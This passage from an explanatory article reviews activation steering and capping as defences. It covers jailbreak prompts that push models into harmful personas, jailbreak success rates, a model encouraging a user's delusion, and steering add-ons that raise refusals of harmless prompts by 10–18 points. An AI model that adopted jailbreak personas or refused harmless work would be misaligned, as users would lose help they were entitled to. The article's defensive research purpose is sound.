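Capping leaves a state unchanged if its projection $v^\top h$ is at or above the floor, and otherwise raises the projection to the floor. With a floor of 10, projections of 12, 9 and 4 become 12, 10 and 10. A constant vector strong enough to raise the lowest to 10 would add 6 to all three, giving 18, 15 and 10, and could push the first two beyond their natural range. A capped state has an ordinary value along the axis but is otherwise the same as the state that drifted, so the combination may still be unusual.

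Lu and colleagues capped activations in eight of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall overall on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

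These results are better than those for most constant vectors. But without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, so a 60% cut would still leave a rate of roughly 26–35%. They chose the layers and the floor based on scores from the same kinds of test, so the results may look better than they would on new prompts. None of the four benchmarks covered coding or tool use.

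They also replayed a few long conversations with capping switched on. In one, the uncapped Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were awakening a new kind of mind, while the capped model responded with appropriate caution. The simulated user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replay does not show how a person would have reacted to the capped answers.

Capping probably acts more often than its description suggests. The floor that worked best was the 25th percentile of a large set of responses, some from the model's usual character and some from other roles. This is close to the average for the usual character, so many ordinary answers probably fall below it too. Lu and colleagues describe running capping in production as an open challenge.

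### A floor calibrated in English

Lu and colleagues calibrated the axis and the floor on English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. The model's average state in its usual character was above the floor in English and below it in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore leave the average English state unchanged but shift the average state in every other language, generally by more for languages with less text on the web (rank correlation 0.83).

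The axis also differs between languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, although two separate extractions agreed at 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili.

Yoo and colleagues measured these positions without running a capped model, so their work doesn't show how capping would change the answers. Reassuringly, when they steered towards the usual character during jailbreaks in nine languages, strong steering along the English axis reduced harmful answers about as much as steering along each language's own axis.

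Even so, the floor shows how a change can pass tests before release and cause problems only in use, like the dormant changes in Grant and colleagues' toy network. Suppose a capped model gives bad answers to 10% of Swahili prompts and to no others. If Swahili makes up 0.1% of a test set of 5,000 prompts, the set contains five Swahili prompts, and there is a 59% chance that the model answers all five well. A product that receives a million prompts a day in the same mix would give about 100 bad answers daily. A separate test set of 300 Swahili prompts would reveal about 30 bad answers.

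A test's subject matter can hide a change in the same way. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, models drifted most when discussing emotional problems or their own nature, and little when helping with code, so a test made up of coding tasks would rarely trigger a large correction.

### The case for steering in products

Steering offers a developer control that is hard to get by other means. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small add-ons to make models follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. One version steers with a strength that depends on the current state:

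$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^\top h + b\big)\, v$$

Training determines $w$, $b$ and $v$, and the developer chooses $\alpha$. The other version is a small adjustment to the weights. Lowet and Kurzeja trained each add-on on about 18,000 synthetic documents that illustrate the principles. They then subtracted the effect of a matching add-on trained on documents about careful work, to remove whatever came from the documents' format.

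The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B. Against jailbreaks that build up over several turns, the add-ons raised the rate of successful defence by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from a constant refusal vector. The add-ons also kept working in long contexts, because steering acts at every token. Instructions in the system prompt did not work in long contexts. As more text separated them from the attack, the prompted model eventually did worse than one with no instructions.

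The add-ons that Lowet and Kurzeja trained on a base model also worked on its chat version without further training. A provider could raise $\alpha$ for a suspicious session and lower it for everyone else, which retraining does not allow. Activation steering leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model for the next conversation. Berg and Kaiser's results showed that switching it off in the middle of a conversation does not fully restore the original model.

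At the default strength, the add-ons raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 10–18 percentage points. They also lowered its scores in coding and tool use, but had little effect on knowledge and mathematics. Lu and colleagues' benchmarks would have missed much of this damage.

Side effects alone do not rule out steering, because fine-tuning has them too, as emergent misalignment shows. A developer can run the same tests on a steered model, a fine-tuned one and a prompted one, then choose the one that behaves best.

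### Testing the combined system

Cao and colleagues recommend evaluating the deployed intervention along with the weights. The system under test then includes the vector, the layers and token positions where it acts, any condition or floor, and the system prompt. Changing any of these produces a different system. Updating the weights does too, because a floor that suits one version's activations may not suit the next version's.

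If a product can vary the steering strength, the tests should cover the whole range in small steps. A developer who tested Cao and colleagues' vector only at strengths 1 and 5 would have missed the peak between them. The tests should also check whether the answers remain coherent, so that testers don't mistake garbled text for safe behaviour.

The tests also have to cover much more than the behaviour the developer wanted to change, including social behaviours, moral judgements and harmless prompts close to the target. Testers should report results separately for each language, subject and conversation length, with enough prompts in each group to reveal a failure that an overall average would hide. Running the unsteered model on the same prompts shows which failures the steering introduced.

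No test set will cover every context, so some checks have to continue after release. Capping makes one such check easy, because the rule already calculates how far each state falls below the floor. A developer can record how often and how strongly the cap acts, and compare both with the figures from testing. If the cap acts far more often on one group of users than it did in the tests, the product is running in conditions the tests did not cover.
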